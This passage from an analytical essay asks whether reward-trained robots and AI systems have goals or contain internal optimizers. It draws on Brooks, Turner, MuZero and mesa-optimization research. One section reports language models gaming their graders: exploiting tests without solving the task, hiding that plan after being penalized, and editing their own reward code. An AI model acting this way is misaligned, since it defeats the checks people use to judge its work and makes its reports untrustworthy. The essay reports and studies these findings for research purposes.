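where $v$ is speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $h$ is the height of the hip. The robot's values for its three gaits were 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11. The corresponding figures for sheep, measured where they change from one gait to another, are 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10.

Minimizing energy also reduced torque, foot slip, joint speed and abrupt actions during training. Engineers usually penalize these separately, but this reward didn't include them. In simulation, the learned policy used much less energy per meter than a conventional controller not designed to save energy when walking (30.7 against 87.0 units), but only slightly less when bouncing (90.7 against 93.9).

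The short reward formula was not enough by itself. When Fu and colleagues trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits, so they used gently uneven terrain. They ended a trial whenever the trunk sank below 28 centimeters or leaned too far, which ruled out many postures without any reward term. When they trained a single policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot. To get all three gaits, they first had to train three specialist policies and have the general policy imitate them.

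This is probably the best evidence against the idea that engineers design the behavior through the reward, because nobody designed how the legs interact. The result fits Brooks's view that behavior comes from a body interacting with its environment. Once the reward penalized energy use, the weight of the legs and the unevenness of the ground helped determine the gait.

### Shorter formulas and recorded movement

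Rewards for humanoids have traditionally needed more terms, often over 20. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten to train humanoids in 15 minutes, and almost the same set worked for two robots and three learning algorithms. The reward for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, already had only nine terms in 2021, so this is progress for humanoids more than a general trend toward shorter rewards.

Counting the reward terms also leaves out much of the design. Even the few terms that Seo and colleagues use specify a foot height, a default pose, an upright torso and feet that point the same way without crossing. During training, the program adds left-right mirror images of the robots' experience, which encourages a symmetrical walk. The penalties start small and grow as the robots learn to stay up longer, so the robots can learn to move before they have to move gracefully.

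*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) also uses a simple reward, because a real humanoid, unlike a simulated one, can't easily measure its own speed. It rewards the robot for following a commanded pattern of acceleration, which the robot's inertial sensor can measure. Like the switch on Genghis's belly, the sensor provides feedback from the robot's own body. Two humanoids walk with policies learned from only 14 minutes of experience. Learning this fast also depends on two other design choices, stiff joint controllers and mirrored experience, which together cut falls during training by 81 percent. Without them, learning takes over an hour.

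To train robots to dance or lift boxes, engineers increasingly use recordings of human movement instead of describing the behavior in the reward. Software converts the recorded movement to the robot's proportions, and the policy earns reward for matching the result. Seo and colleagues used this method to train a humanoid to perform a dance lasting more than two minutes. *OmniRetarget* needs only five reward terms because its conversion preserves the contact between the body, the objects and the ground. Earlier projects used many extra terms to compensate for errors in the recordings, such as feet that leave the ground at the wrong moment.

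These short rewards understate how much people specify. A recording specifies where each part of the body should be at every moment, which is far more detailed than anything in Rudin and colleagues' table. *OmniRetarget*'s policy receives no information about the object the robot is carrying and just follows the recorded path. The robot follows a script of future movements, which Brooks's robots did not have, but it doesn't plan, because it compares no alternatives.

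Software can also write the reward. Eureka, a system that researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, uses a language model to write reward functions as code, trains policies with them, and has the model revise the code based on the results. *Habitats* (2026) includes examples of automatically generated rewards. One made a simulated body crawl by combining a bonus for forward speed with a steep penalty for raising the torso, a penalty for tipping over and a small penalty for large actions. Another made the same body hop on the spot. Anyone reading the first reward could guess that it would produce a crawl. Generating rewards automatically saves people the work of writing them, but the reward still describes the behavior in some detail.

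### What became of the layers

Some engineers combine learned policies with layers much like those of OBELIX, whose designers gave each behavior its own reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four policies for humanoid soccer robots and rewarded each for a different part of the game. Hand-written rules choose among the policies, for example activating one for contested balls when an opponent is within half a meter of the ball. The team judged that training one network for whole matches would take too much computing.

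The team's robots won seven of eight games and their division of the 2024 RoboCup competition. The rules let the team improve the robots between matches. After noticing that the policy for play near the goal worked well, the team enlarged the area in which it took over. In tests on physical robots, the full set of policies scored in 6 of 10 attempts, and without the midfield policy the robots never scored. Removing each of two other policies in turn gave 4 and 3 goals, but ten attempts are too few for those differences to mean much. The layers sit above conventional software for perception and localization, so Brooks would not have endorsed the system as a whole.

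In a policy with a single reward function, the reward weights take over part of the job that priorities did in Brooks's robots, but they settle conflicts differently. Allen's collision reflex stopped the robot regardless of what the upper layers commanded, while a weighted sum can favor a policy that has some collisions if avoiding them would slow the robot too much. The nearest equivalent to Allen's reflex is the rule that ends a trial when the trunk touches something. ANYmal then loses all further reward from that trial, and walking faster at that moment can't make up for the loss. This rule applies only during training and isn't enforced when the policy runs on the robot.

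Engineers have put some of their work into the robot's body. They used to program its limbs to yield as though they had springs and shock absorbers. According to Quanta Magazine, newer electric motors convert current into force so accurately that they also work as force sensors. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, said in the same article that engineers choose such a motor and then leave the rest to millions of simulated attempts. A reward function can be shorter if the hardware already keeps the robot from breaking itself.

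How much engineers still have to specify depends on the behavior. They can leave the timing of the legs to training for a steady four-legged gait, so the strong version of the hidden-designer claim is wrong. They still adjust reward weights, choose terrain and limit posture to make that gait safe and presentable on hardware, and they supply nearly the whole movement for a dance. Brooks was right that useful behavior takes careful engineering, but engineers no longer have to work out how the robot should move to produce it. Rudin and colleagues, for example, had to recognize a dragging leg as a fault, but they didn't have to work out which joint should move, and when, to correct it.

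## Does maximizing reward in training give the trained robot a goal?

Adding an air-time term to a reward function can turn a robot's shuffling walk into a stepping one. A critic of Brooks can argue from cases like this that the robot has its gait because that gait scored well on an explicit objective, and that a different objective would have produced a different gait. The robot's program contains no planner, but the best explanation of its behavior still seems to include something it maximizes. The critic can then conclude that the goal-maximizing picture Brooks wanted to get rid of is correct, and that he only failed to see where the maximizing would happen.

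### Reward as the explanation of every ability

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the strongest version of this argument in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In their example, a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead rivals about them. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognize dirty utensils, remember where things are, and perhaps persuade young children to make less mess.

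Silver and colleagues claim that abilities appear without anybody rewarding them individually, and that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities. The four-legged robot that learned to walk, trot and bounce from a single energy penalty is a small example. Silver and colleagues set aside the trivial version of the claim, that an engineer can get almost any behavior by rewarding it directly, for example with a point for each correctly named object.

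Reward also helps explain why a trained robot behaves as it does, which a description of its mechanism does not. One can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs without mentioning that it has this ability because animals without it get eaten. Similarly, someone examining ANYmal's weights could not learn why the robot lifts its feet so high, but they could learn this from the reward function and the training terrain.

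Silver and colleagues partly agree with Brooks. They expect complicated behavior to come from a simple objective in a complicated environment, and they oppose treating perception, language and other abilities as separate problems. But they include planning among the abilities a squirrel needs, and they expect a rich enough environment to require all of these abilities.

The main evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble fitting the solutions together. AlphaZero learned them together because they all help to win. But it is an awkward example to use against Brooks, because its designers gave it the rules of the game and a built-in planner that searches over future moves. The reward taught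 it which moves to examine and how to judge positions.

The hypothesis is also about behavior that exhibits an ability, and Herbert's behavior looked enough like route planning to fool observers. Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent", so a large collection of reactions would satisfy it as well as a planner would, provided it earned as much reward. However, they think no fixed collection could cope with an environment as varied as the natural world, so the agents they propose keep learning throughout their lives. Most walking robots don't, because engineers freeze their weights before they take their first step in the real world. All of their knowledge is therefore innate in Silver and colleagues' sense, like that of a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion.

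The published reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) objected to compressing everything an agent should care about into one number. That is a reasonable worry about weighted sums of reward terms, but if a robot were trained on several separate rewards, we would still have to ask whether any of them was its goal.

### What shapes an animal and what the animal follows

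Biologists had already met this problem, because natural selection also favors behavior that scores well. McFarland and Bösser's *Intelligent Behaviour in Animals and Robots* (1993) analyzes both animals and robots as autonomous controllers that must manage several tasks. It distinguishes a cost function, which describes how much each activity actually reduces an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing in its environment, from a goal function, which describes the trade-offs the animal makes in its behavior. In a well-adapted animal the two agree closely, because selection has removed animals whose trade-offs were badly wrong.

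Suppose a bird feeds in an open field, where it finds more food but runs a greater risk from hawks. If a second pair of hawks moves in, feeding there immediately becomes more dangerous. But the bird's goal function, which selection and experience shaped, doesn't change right away, so the bird keeps feeding in the open until it learns of the added danger or a predator eats it.

The reward function serves as the cost function in a robot's training. If engineers doubled the torque penalty after copying a policy onto a robot, the robot would walk exactly as before. The trade-off between speed and effort is now part of the robot's gait, and it reflects the old penalty only because engineers trained the policy under that penalty.

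A goal function can be only an observer's summary of behavior. A marble released in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and we can describe it as minimizing its height, but nothing in the marble represents the bottom of the bowl. McFarland and Bösser use the term "goal-directed" only for systems in which an explicit representation of the goal helps to steer the behavior. But they judge intelligence by results, and one of their examples is the moth's simple but effective hearing. On their view, a walking policy could count as intelligent whether or not it is goal-directed.

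### Goals that disappear in the compiler

The robot Flakey shows how a designer's goal can shape a machine without being stored in it. The details are in Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, which describes a programming language named Gapps. The programmer writes a top-level goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. One rule covers the goal of being at a place. If the robot is not facing the place, it should achieve facing it, and otherwise it should achieve having moved toward it. With further rules for turning and driving, the compiler reduces the goal to pairs of conditions and actions, roughly:

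| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Not facing the place | Turn toward it |
| Facing the place | Drive forward |

The compiler then turns the pairs into a circuit that outputs the action paired with the first true condition. The circuit does this in a fixed, short time on every cycle. Kaelbling wanted that guarantee because planning can take too long when the world is changing, and she thought most of what any agent does is routine enough to do without planning.

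The rules can handle tasks that seem to need a plan. A robot that has to collect both a hammer and a saw can't just combine the programs for fetching each one, because no action suits both programs when the tools are in different rooms. Kaelbling's rule has the robot fetch the closer tool first, then keep hold of it while fetching the other. The programmer works out this order beforehand. The compiled circuit has signals for such things as whether the robot has the hammer and which tool is closer, but it does not form and compare different ways of collecting the tools.

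In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein distinguish static goals from dynamic goals, a distinction that fits trained robots well. A static goal is a statement that the designers build the agent to make true. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call such a goal "nothing more than a specification" and consider it somewhat superfluous to attribute it to the agent, although doing so can help the designer think. A dynamic goal changes while the agent is running, and here they find it useful to describe the agent's action as a function of its current goal and its information about the world.

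The T1 humanoid's reward function is something like a static goal, and the velocity command from the joystick is something like a dynamic one.

Reinforcement learning differs from a compiler in two ways. Kaelbling proved that her compiler is correct, meaning that whenever a condition in the compiled program holds, the associated action leads to the goal. This guarantee is weak, since the action only has to be consistent with reaching the goal eventually, but reinforcement learning usually provides no proof even of that. More importantly, Kaelbling's compiler assembles its circuit from rules that somebody wrote, so a programmer can work out what the circuit contains. Reinforcement learning searches a huge range of networks, some of which may represent a goal. Gapps therefore shows that an objective can shape a controller without being represented in it. That is enough to reject the inference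 from "selected for reward" to "pursues reward", but not to establish which kind of network training actually finds.

### Reward as a change to the weights

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the corresponding argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). In a policy-gradient method such as PPO, the reward helps determine the size and direction of each weight update, but the policy does not normally receive the reward as an input. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, even if that computation has nothing to do with reward.

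Turner's example is a robot that learns to put trash away because a person presses a button whenever it succeeds. At the moment of success, the network is presumably processing trash, so the update strengthens abilities such as recognizing and grasping it. Suppose the robot later becomes capable enough to understand that pressing the button changes its weights. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that acts to get trash put away would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot stop tidying.

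When training selects policies for high reward, Turner argues, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only rewarded destination in training is also the only red object, a policy that goes to the red object earns exactly as much as one that pursues reward. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but did not produce people who mainly care about it.

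*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states an agent acts to bring about from the metric that scores its success, and in doing so shows the limits of the evolutionary comparison. People are born with few target states, such as suckling, and acquire most of them from feedback during their lives. The distinction therefore has to hold within a single learner as well as between a species and its members. People learn and act at the same time, but a robot whose training has ended only acts, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

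Reward shaping also supports Turner's view. Adding a potential-based reward changes the reward at nearly every step but leaves the best policy unchanged. Two teams could therefore train with quite different rewards and end up with the same network. If that network pursued "its reward", no one could say which of the two rewards it was pursuing.

Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that these don't contradict his view, because they assume much more exploration than a real agent does. An algorithm that met their conditions would eventually send its agent across the world to take an extremely rewarding drug, because it would have tried everything. Simulated walkers can explore far more than a physical robot, since falling doesn't damage them, but their random variations stay close to what the policy already does.

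Turner restricts most of his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. PPO, the usual choice for walking robots, is one of these methods, so the restriction does not weaken the reply on Brooks's behalf. For systems built differently, the title of Turner's essay is broader than his argument supports.

### MuZero acts on predicted reward

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, is a clear counterexample to the general claim that reward stays behind in training. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Unlike AlphaZero, it searches without being given the rules, because it learns its own model for looking ahead. One part of its network turns the recent observations $o$ into an internal state $s_0$. Another takes a state and a possible action $a_k$, and predicts the reward and the next state. A third predicts which moves are promising, $p_k$, and how much reward will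 follow, $v_k$:

$$s_0 = h(o), \qquad (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k-1}, a_k), \qquad (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)$$

Before each move, MuZero uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions internally. It scores a sequence of $n$ actions by

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{n} v_n$$

which adds up the predicted rewards along the way and the predicted value of the state at the end.

In an Atari game where the reward is the increase in score, one action might pick up a nearby coin worth 1 and lead to a state with a predicted value of 2. With $\gamma$ set to 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple, its total is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. Another action might earn nothing at first, then 5 on the next step, and lead to a state with a predicted value of 4, for a total of $0 + 0.9 \times 5 + 0.81 \times 4 = 7.74$. The search favors the second action, so MuZero passes up the coin. The published version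 ran 50 of these simulations for each Atari move and 800 for each board-game move.

The prediction of reward therefore helps select the move. Reversing the signs of $r$ and $v$ in a trained MuZero would make the search begin to favor sequences with worse predicted outcomes, with no retraining. The predictions of promising moves would still favor the moves it used to play, so its play might be erratic before it consistently chose losing moves. Deleting the reward function used to train the T1 would not change how the trained robot moves.

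MuZero still chooses its actions using a learned estimate of the reward. If the game began to award points for something else and the weights stayed frozen, MuZero would keep pursuing whatever used to score. This is consistent with Turner's view that even a program with this kind of search would not care about reward for its own sake. He expects only agents such as AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, to do so, and he suspects that the difference depends on the share of computation devoted to search during use. But whether or not MuZero cares about the score, it has an explicit objective and compares possible futures, and Brooks objected to both.

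### Language models that know they are being graded

MuZero's designers built it to predict reward. The harder case is a system that might come to reason about reward without anyone designing it to. The best candidates are language models trained by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks.

A walking policy typically begins training with random weights, so it has no concept of reward for training to strengthen. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from a vast amount of text, some of which discusses graders, tests and reward functions. If it produces a line of reasoning about its grader during training and then scores well, the update can strengthen that reasoning through the mechanism Turner describes. He noted in 2022 that he had not yet analyzed what prior training on text would change.

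Some models do reason this way. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training on programming tasks sometimes wrote out a plan to pass the automatic tests without solving the problem, and then carried it out. When the researchers penalized such passages, the model learned to leave them out but often still exploited the tests. Also in 2025, METR, which tests AI models, found that recent models exploited the scoring far more often on a set of tasks where they could see the scoring code than on a set where they mostly could not.

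This is good evidence that some trained models represent what their graders check and act on it, but weaker evidence that they want reward. A model that writes "this will score higher" may be using a common phrase for doing well, repeating how texts describe AI systems, or treating a good score as a means to something else. OpenAI's result with the penalty also shows that a model's written reasoning can differ from its behavior, so reading the text more closely won't settle whether the model wants reward.

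The choice these models faced was also usually the wrong one for testing whether they pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A programmer's test suite rarely offers that choice, because an honest solution passes the tests too. A model that cheats on a hard problem may simply have found an easier way to pass. Anthropic researchers ran a closer test in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery and moving on to more blatant cheating, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model altered that code, which it had never been trained to do, in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

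### Whether the reward is in use

These cases suggest that reward is a trained system's goal, in the sense that matters for Brooks, if the system represents the reward or a stand-in for it and uses that representation to choose what to do. Good performance is not enough. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that even a bottle cap maximizes some objective if we can pick the objective afterward, such as a score of 1 for behaving exactly as a bottle cap does.

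Researchers can also apply the criterion experimentally by changing the supposed stand-in while leaving the rest of the system alone. If the system uses the stand-in, its behavior should change in the direction that the new values favor.

| System | What remains of the reward when it acts | Does the system use it to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Walking policy on the T1 | The velocity command, which the reward function compared with the robot's speed | It uses the command, but no known part of it computes a score |
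| OBELIX | A stored estimate of future reward for each action | Yes, except when it acts at random |
| MuZero | Predictions of reward and value | Yes, by comparing sequences of actions |
| Language-model agent | Whatever it has learned or can read about its grader | In some runs, though researchers can rarely confirm it |

OBELIX is closer to MuZero than the T1 is, which is a little surprising for a robot built on Brooks's architecture. Although OBELIX did not plan, changing its stored estimates would have changed its behavior at once.

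The T1's critic estimated future reward, but it was used only in training. In some other systems the policy and the critic share layers, and a probe of those layers might well recover a prediction of reward. That would meet only half of the criterion, since the prediction could be left over from training without affecting the motors. A walking policy has little obvious use for such a prediction, because it has no list of alternatives to rank, but nobody can rule out that it uses one by examining the program alone.

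For a language-model agent, the answer can differ from one run to the next. A model that reads the scoring code and shapes its solution to fit is using a stand-in for the reward then, but the same model may solve the next problem without considering how it will be checked. Such a model could be evidence against Brooks's view when it directs a robot, even if the network that moves the robot's legs is not.

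A system can also fail this test and still have a goal. If Turner is right about the trash robot, training could give the robot an internal state that represents trash being in the can and steers its behavior until the trash is there. Brooks would have to count that state as an explicit goal, even though the robot doesn't represent reward.

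## Does a trained policy have to be an optimizer inside?

A robot that represents trash being in the can may never search for ways to get it there, because it could have a suitable reaction ready for every situation it meets. In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether a robot could store that many reactions. They were thinking of logic circuits and decision trees, but most of the argument also applies to neural networks.

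### A reaction for every situation

Marcel Schoppers wanted a planner to do its work before the robot started moving. A conventional planner takes a starting state and a goal and returns a sequence of actions. The planner in Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987) took only the goal, so it had to work out a reaction for each situation it anticipated. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. If somebody moves a block while the robot is working, the robot takes the action planned for the new situation. A trained policy has much the same form, except that its reactions come from reinforcement learning.

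Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), replied that such plans would be impossibly large. A robot with $n$ on/off sensors can face $2^n$ situations. Even if it only has to decide whether to act, there are $2^{2^n}$ different universal plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that an engineer can build from $g$ logic gates, which is at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+1}$$

There are 16 types of two-input gate, and the circuit's one output and each gate input can connect to any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. There are as many circuits as plans only if $g$ is at least on the order of $2^n$, so each added sensor roughly doubles the size of the circuit that a typical plan needs.

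Ginsberg also doubted that stored reactions would be good enough. Schoppers had imagined a baby who keeps knocking over the robot's blocks. A robot with a universal plan might put the first block back, go to fetch the second, find the first moved again, and repeat this indefinitely. A person would soon try something new, such as locking the baby in the bathroom or carrying both blocks at once.

His conclusion was narrower than his title suggests. He accepted that engineers can prepare a robot for all the reasonably likely situations, and he thought approximate universal plans were viable for "precognitive activities such as locomotion". He suggested calling behavior cognitive if the agent can improve it by spending more mental effort. A walking policy that makes one fixed pass through its network is not cognitive by this definition, so today's walking robots are not counterexamples to his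 argument.

### Blockhead stacks the blocks

David Chapman, a graduate student in the MIT laboratory where Brooks worked, had helped write Pengi, a program that played a video game without making plans. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary functions, most of which have no pattern. Real tasks have patterns that a circuit can exploit. Ginsberg's count would also imply that vision is impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

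Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine labeled blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9!, or 362,880, arrangements. Chapman took one day to write Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. Its central circuit had 152 gates. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements.

Blockhead uses a few visual markers, which are pointers it moves around the image, instead of keeping a list of where the blocks are. One marker sits on the block to copy next, and a second finds another block with the same letter. A third climbs to the top of the pile containing that second block. If the third marker ends up higher than the second, something is covering the block, so Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the new stack and moves the first marker up by one. The same procedure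 works whatever blocks are on top, so it covers a vast number of arrangements.

The count of 152 gates makes Blockhead look somewhat simpler than it was. It leaves out the visual system, which Chapman did not really build and which read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. The markers also give Blockhead a memory, whereas Ginsberg's universal plans depended only on the current sensor readings. Chapman also found the pattern himself. He wrote that describing and exploiting such regularities was most of the work of designing a system like Pengi, and in a trained network the training optimizer has to do that work.

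Schoppers later found a similar saving in his own universal plans. With $N$ blocks there are roughly $N^N$ situations, but *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) showed that the plans grew only as $N^3$. Ignoring constant factors, nine blocks give about 387 million situations but a plan size of 729. He attributed the saving to variables, which let one rule refer to whichever block is in the way.

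### What a million weights can hold

Ginsberg's counting argument still applies to neural networks, which can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. Suppose a robot has 40 on/off sensors and makes a single yes-or-no decision. It can face $2^{40}$ situations, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, so there are about $2^{1.1 \times 10^{12}}$ possible policies. A network with a million 32-bit weights is specified by $3.2 \times 10^7$ bits, so it can represent at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^7}$ of them. Writing out an arbitrary policy would take 137 gigabytes, while the network takes 4 megabytes, so each bit of the weights has to account for about 34,000 situations on average.

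The T1 humanoid's network has even less room to store a table of choices, with about 190,000 weights and 47 inputs, most of them continuous. By contrast, OBELIX, the box-pushing robot, had only 18 input bits and five actions. A complete table of its choices would fit in about 76 kilobytes, so it was limited by too little experience rather than too little storage.

A trained network can therefore represent only policies with a much shorter description than a full table. We can't tell from the count what that description is. It could be a smooth formula, like the one Brooks's robot Allen used to turn sonar distances into a repulsive force. It could be a routine like Blockhead's. It could also be a search procedure, which can be short and still produce a different answer for every problem.

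### Small, fast and complete

Jonsson and Backstrom proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that, for certain families of planning problems, no universal plan can be small, fast and complete unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and complete if it gets the robot to the goal whenever the goal is reachable. The proof turns each logical formula into a planning problem that has a solution exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A small, fast and complete universal plan could therefore quickly determine whether any formula of a given size can be satisfied, which would contradict the conjecture.

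The problem is trivial if the policy can be either large or slow. An enormous table, arranged as a decision tree, quickly gives the best action in every situation. A short planning program can instead compute a shortest plan at every step, take the first action and discard the rest. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) had similarly described stored reactions as a way to save time by using more space.

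The table and the planner can choose the same action in every situation, so someone who recorded only the actions could not tell which was controlling the robot.

The theorem applies to every small, fast mechanism, including a network that searches, so it does not show that capable networks must search internally. A network that makes one short pass has little time to search, so it will fail on some of these problems whatever it computes. The theorem also concerns the hardest problems in a family, and recovering from a kick is probably not one of them.

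### What counts as an optimizer

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. The short planning program fits this definition. Training does too, since it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also searches in this way, the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term they coined using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

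Hubinger and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure rather than on what it achieves. For example, somebody searched through possible shapes to find a bottle cap that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap is not an optimizer because it does no searching. Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and that he and his colleagues deliberately chose a mechanistic definition for their paper.

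The definition requires little. OBELIX did not plan, but it compared five stored scores, which was a search of sorts. The robot's designers programmed that comparison, so it was not learned through training.

An optimizing process can produce something that does not optimize, such as a bottle cap. The fact that engineers trained a policy by maximizing reward therefore does not entail that the policy searches for anything when it acts. For example, a network trained to win at tic-tac-toe has no need to look ahead, because the game has a perfect strategy made of a few simple rules. A critic of Brooks therefore has to argue that internal search is likely for a particular kind of task and network.

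### Where the searching gets done

Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of when training would favor internal search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates still under consideration. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in all, and the robot has to cope with $N$ kinds of problem that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits on each problem as the robot meets it. It spreads the remaining bits evenly over the $N$ kinds of problem. Each problem then receives

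$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training should favor whatever $x$ makes this largest.

As an illustration, $P$ could be 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure that contributes 20 bits per problem could use 400 of them. With 10 kinds of problem, tuning reactions directly gives each one $1000/10 = 100$ bits, while building the search procedure first gives $600/10 + 20 = 80$. With 100 kinds, direct tuning gives 10 bits and the search procedure gives $6 + 20 = 26$. The two are equal at 20 kinds. Search does better in varied environments because the robot can apply all of it to the current problem, while advance tuning is divided among all the kinds of problem.

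The paper calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and the most questionable one resembles Ginsberg's. Ginsberg assumed that every combination of sensor readings could occur and could need its own action, and the toy model assumes that every kind of problem needs its own policy. Chapman's objection applies here too. If the same reflex works on 100 kinds of terrain, training can tune that reflex once, and $N$ is effectively close to 1. The number of different solutions an environment requires therefore matters more than how varied the environment is.

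A related argument is based on compression. In a maze with 5,000 junctions, each offering two ways to go, a list of the right turns takes 5,000 bits. A program that solves any maze might take far fewer. If training is biased toward short descriptions, it could produce a general maze solver even from practice in a single maze.

It is less clear how strongly neural network training favors short descriptions. Genes have to specify a brain indirectly and in limited space, but training sets every weight directly and does not reward a network for leaving weights unused. Engineers sometimes add a penalty on large weights, and some evidence suggests that networks tend to learn simple functions even without one.

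Training must also be able to reach a search procedure by small steps. It adjusts weights to improve the score slightly at each step, so it may never find an algorithm that works only when all its parts are in place. For example, generating options is useless without a way to evaluate them. But even looking one move ahead can prevent some mistakes, so a network could start there and gradually look further.

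Search takes time and space to store intermediate results. If a network has to answer quickly, training may favor storing conclusions in advance over searching for them when the network acts. Memory weakens this effect because it lets the network continue a calculation over several steps.

### Walking compared with pushing boxes

These conditions lead to different predictions for different tasks. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good.

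| Condition | Blind walking policy | Network that solves Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of solutions | Slopes, steps and mud call for similar corrections | Each layout needs its own sequence of pushes |
| Compression | A fairly smooth formula from tilt and joint readings covers most cases | Layouts share rules but not solutions, which favors a general procedure |
| Reachability | A slightly better reflex earns slightly more reward | A partly built search may earn little or nothing |
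| Time before acting | About 20 milliseconds, and hesitation can mean a fall | As long as the designers allow, since the boxes stay put |
| Memory | From one previous output to a few seconds of readings | Possibly none, but many designs carry results from step to step |

For blind walking, nearly every condition favors stored reactions. The T1's policy has only three hidden layers, and its training gave little weight to events more than a few seconds ahead. The network could in principle compare two or three possible footfalls in one pass, because it can do several calculations in parallel. But it would have to predict the result of each, score them and choose one within those three layers, when a direct reaction already works.

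Sokoban looks like a much better place to find search, although getting the search started is difficult. A network that only reacted to familiar patterns would keep encountering layouts where the usual push traps a box.

### An optimizer that training did produce

Hubinger and colleagues had no confirmed example of a mesa-optimizer in 2019 and expected them mainly in more advanced systems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, report one in a prediction task. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next observation in an artificial sequence. In the simplest version, each sequence has its own fixed matrix that turns one observation into the next. No single stored formula predicts every sequence, so the network has to work out the rule for each one from the observations so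 far.

Their hypothesis was that the network fits a small model $\Phi$ to the sequence as it reads, by reducing the error

$$L(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\lVert s_{t+1} - \Phi s_t\rVert^2$$

where $s_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. Start from a guess of $\Phi = 0$ and correct it by 0.1 times the downhill slope of the error. The first correction is $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, which makes the predicted next number 4. Repeating the correction moves $\Phi$ to 1.5 and then 1.75, so the prediction rises to 6 and then 7. It approaches 8, the right answer for a sequence that doubles. The weights of the network do not change during any of this, since $\Phi$ exists only in its internal activity.

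The team proved that a simplified transformer layer can perform one such correction if it receives neighboring observations side by side. They then looked for this arrangement in trained networks and found that linear probes could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, as the theory predicted. The deeper networks seem to use a more efficient version of the method, which first transforms the data so that fewer corrections are needed.

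This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce an internal optimization procedure that nobody programmed. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the objective is to fit past observations, and the network does not select actions and is not optimizing for any outcome outside itself. The network also may not represent the objective explicitly, since it can apply the correction without computing the total error. The researchers chose a task in which each sequence needs its own fit, and that variety should favor an internal optimization procedure.

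A robot could use something similar without planning. A policy with a few seconds of memory might estimate how slippery the floor is by fitting a model to its recent joint readings, then react according to a stored formula. Such a policy would contain an optimizer, but would use it to estimate slipperiness, not to choose movements.

### Search or a collection of heuristics

Some alignment researchers expect networks to converge on search as they become more capable. They argue that training can reuse one general problem solver for every task, whereas the number of separate rules of thumb has to grow with the number of tasks. Their favorite examples are chess and Go, where the strongest programs in 2019 used search procedures written by people. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well. They also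 suggested that an AI system surrounded by people would benefit from predicting them. Because people plan, a network that models them may learn a planning procedure, which it could then use for its own decisions.

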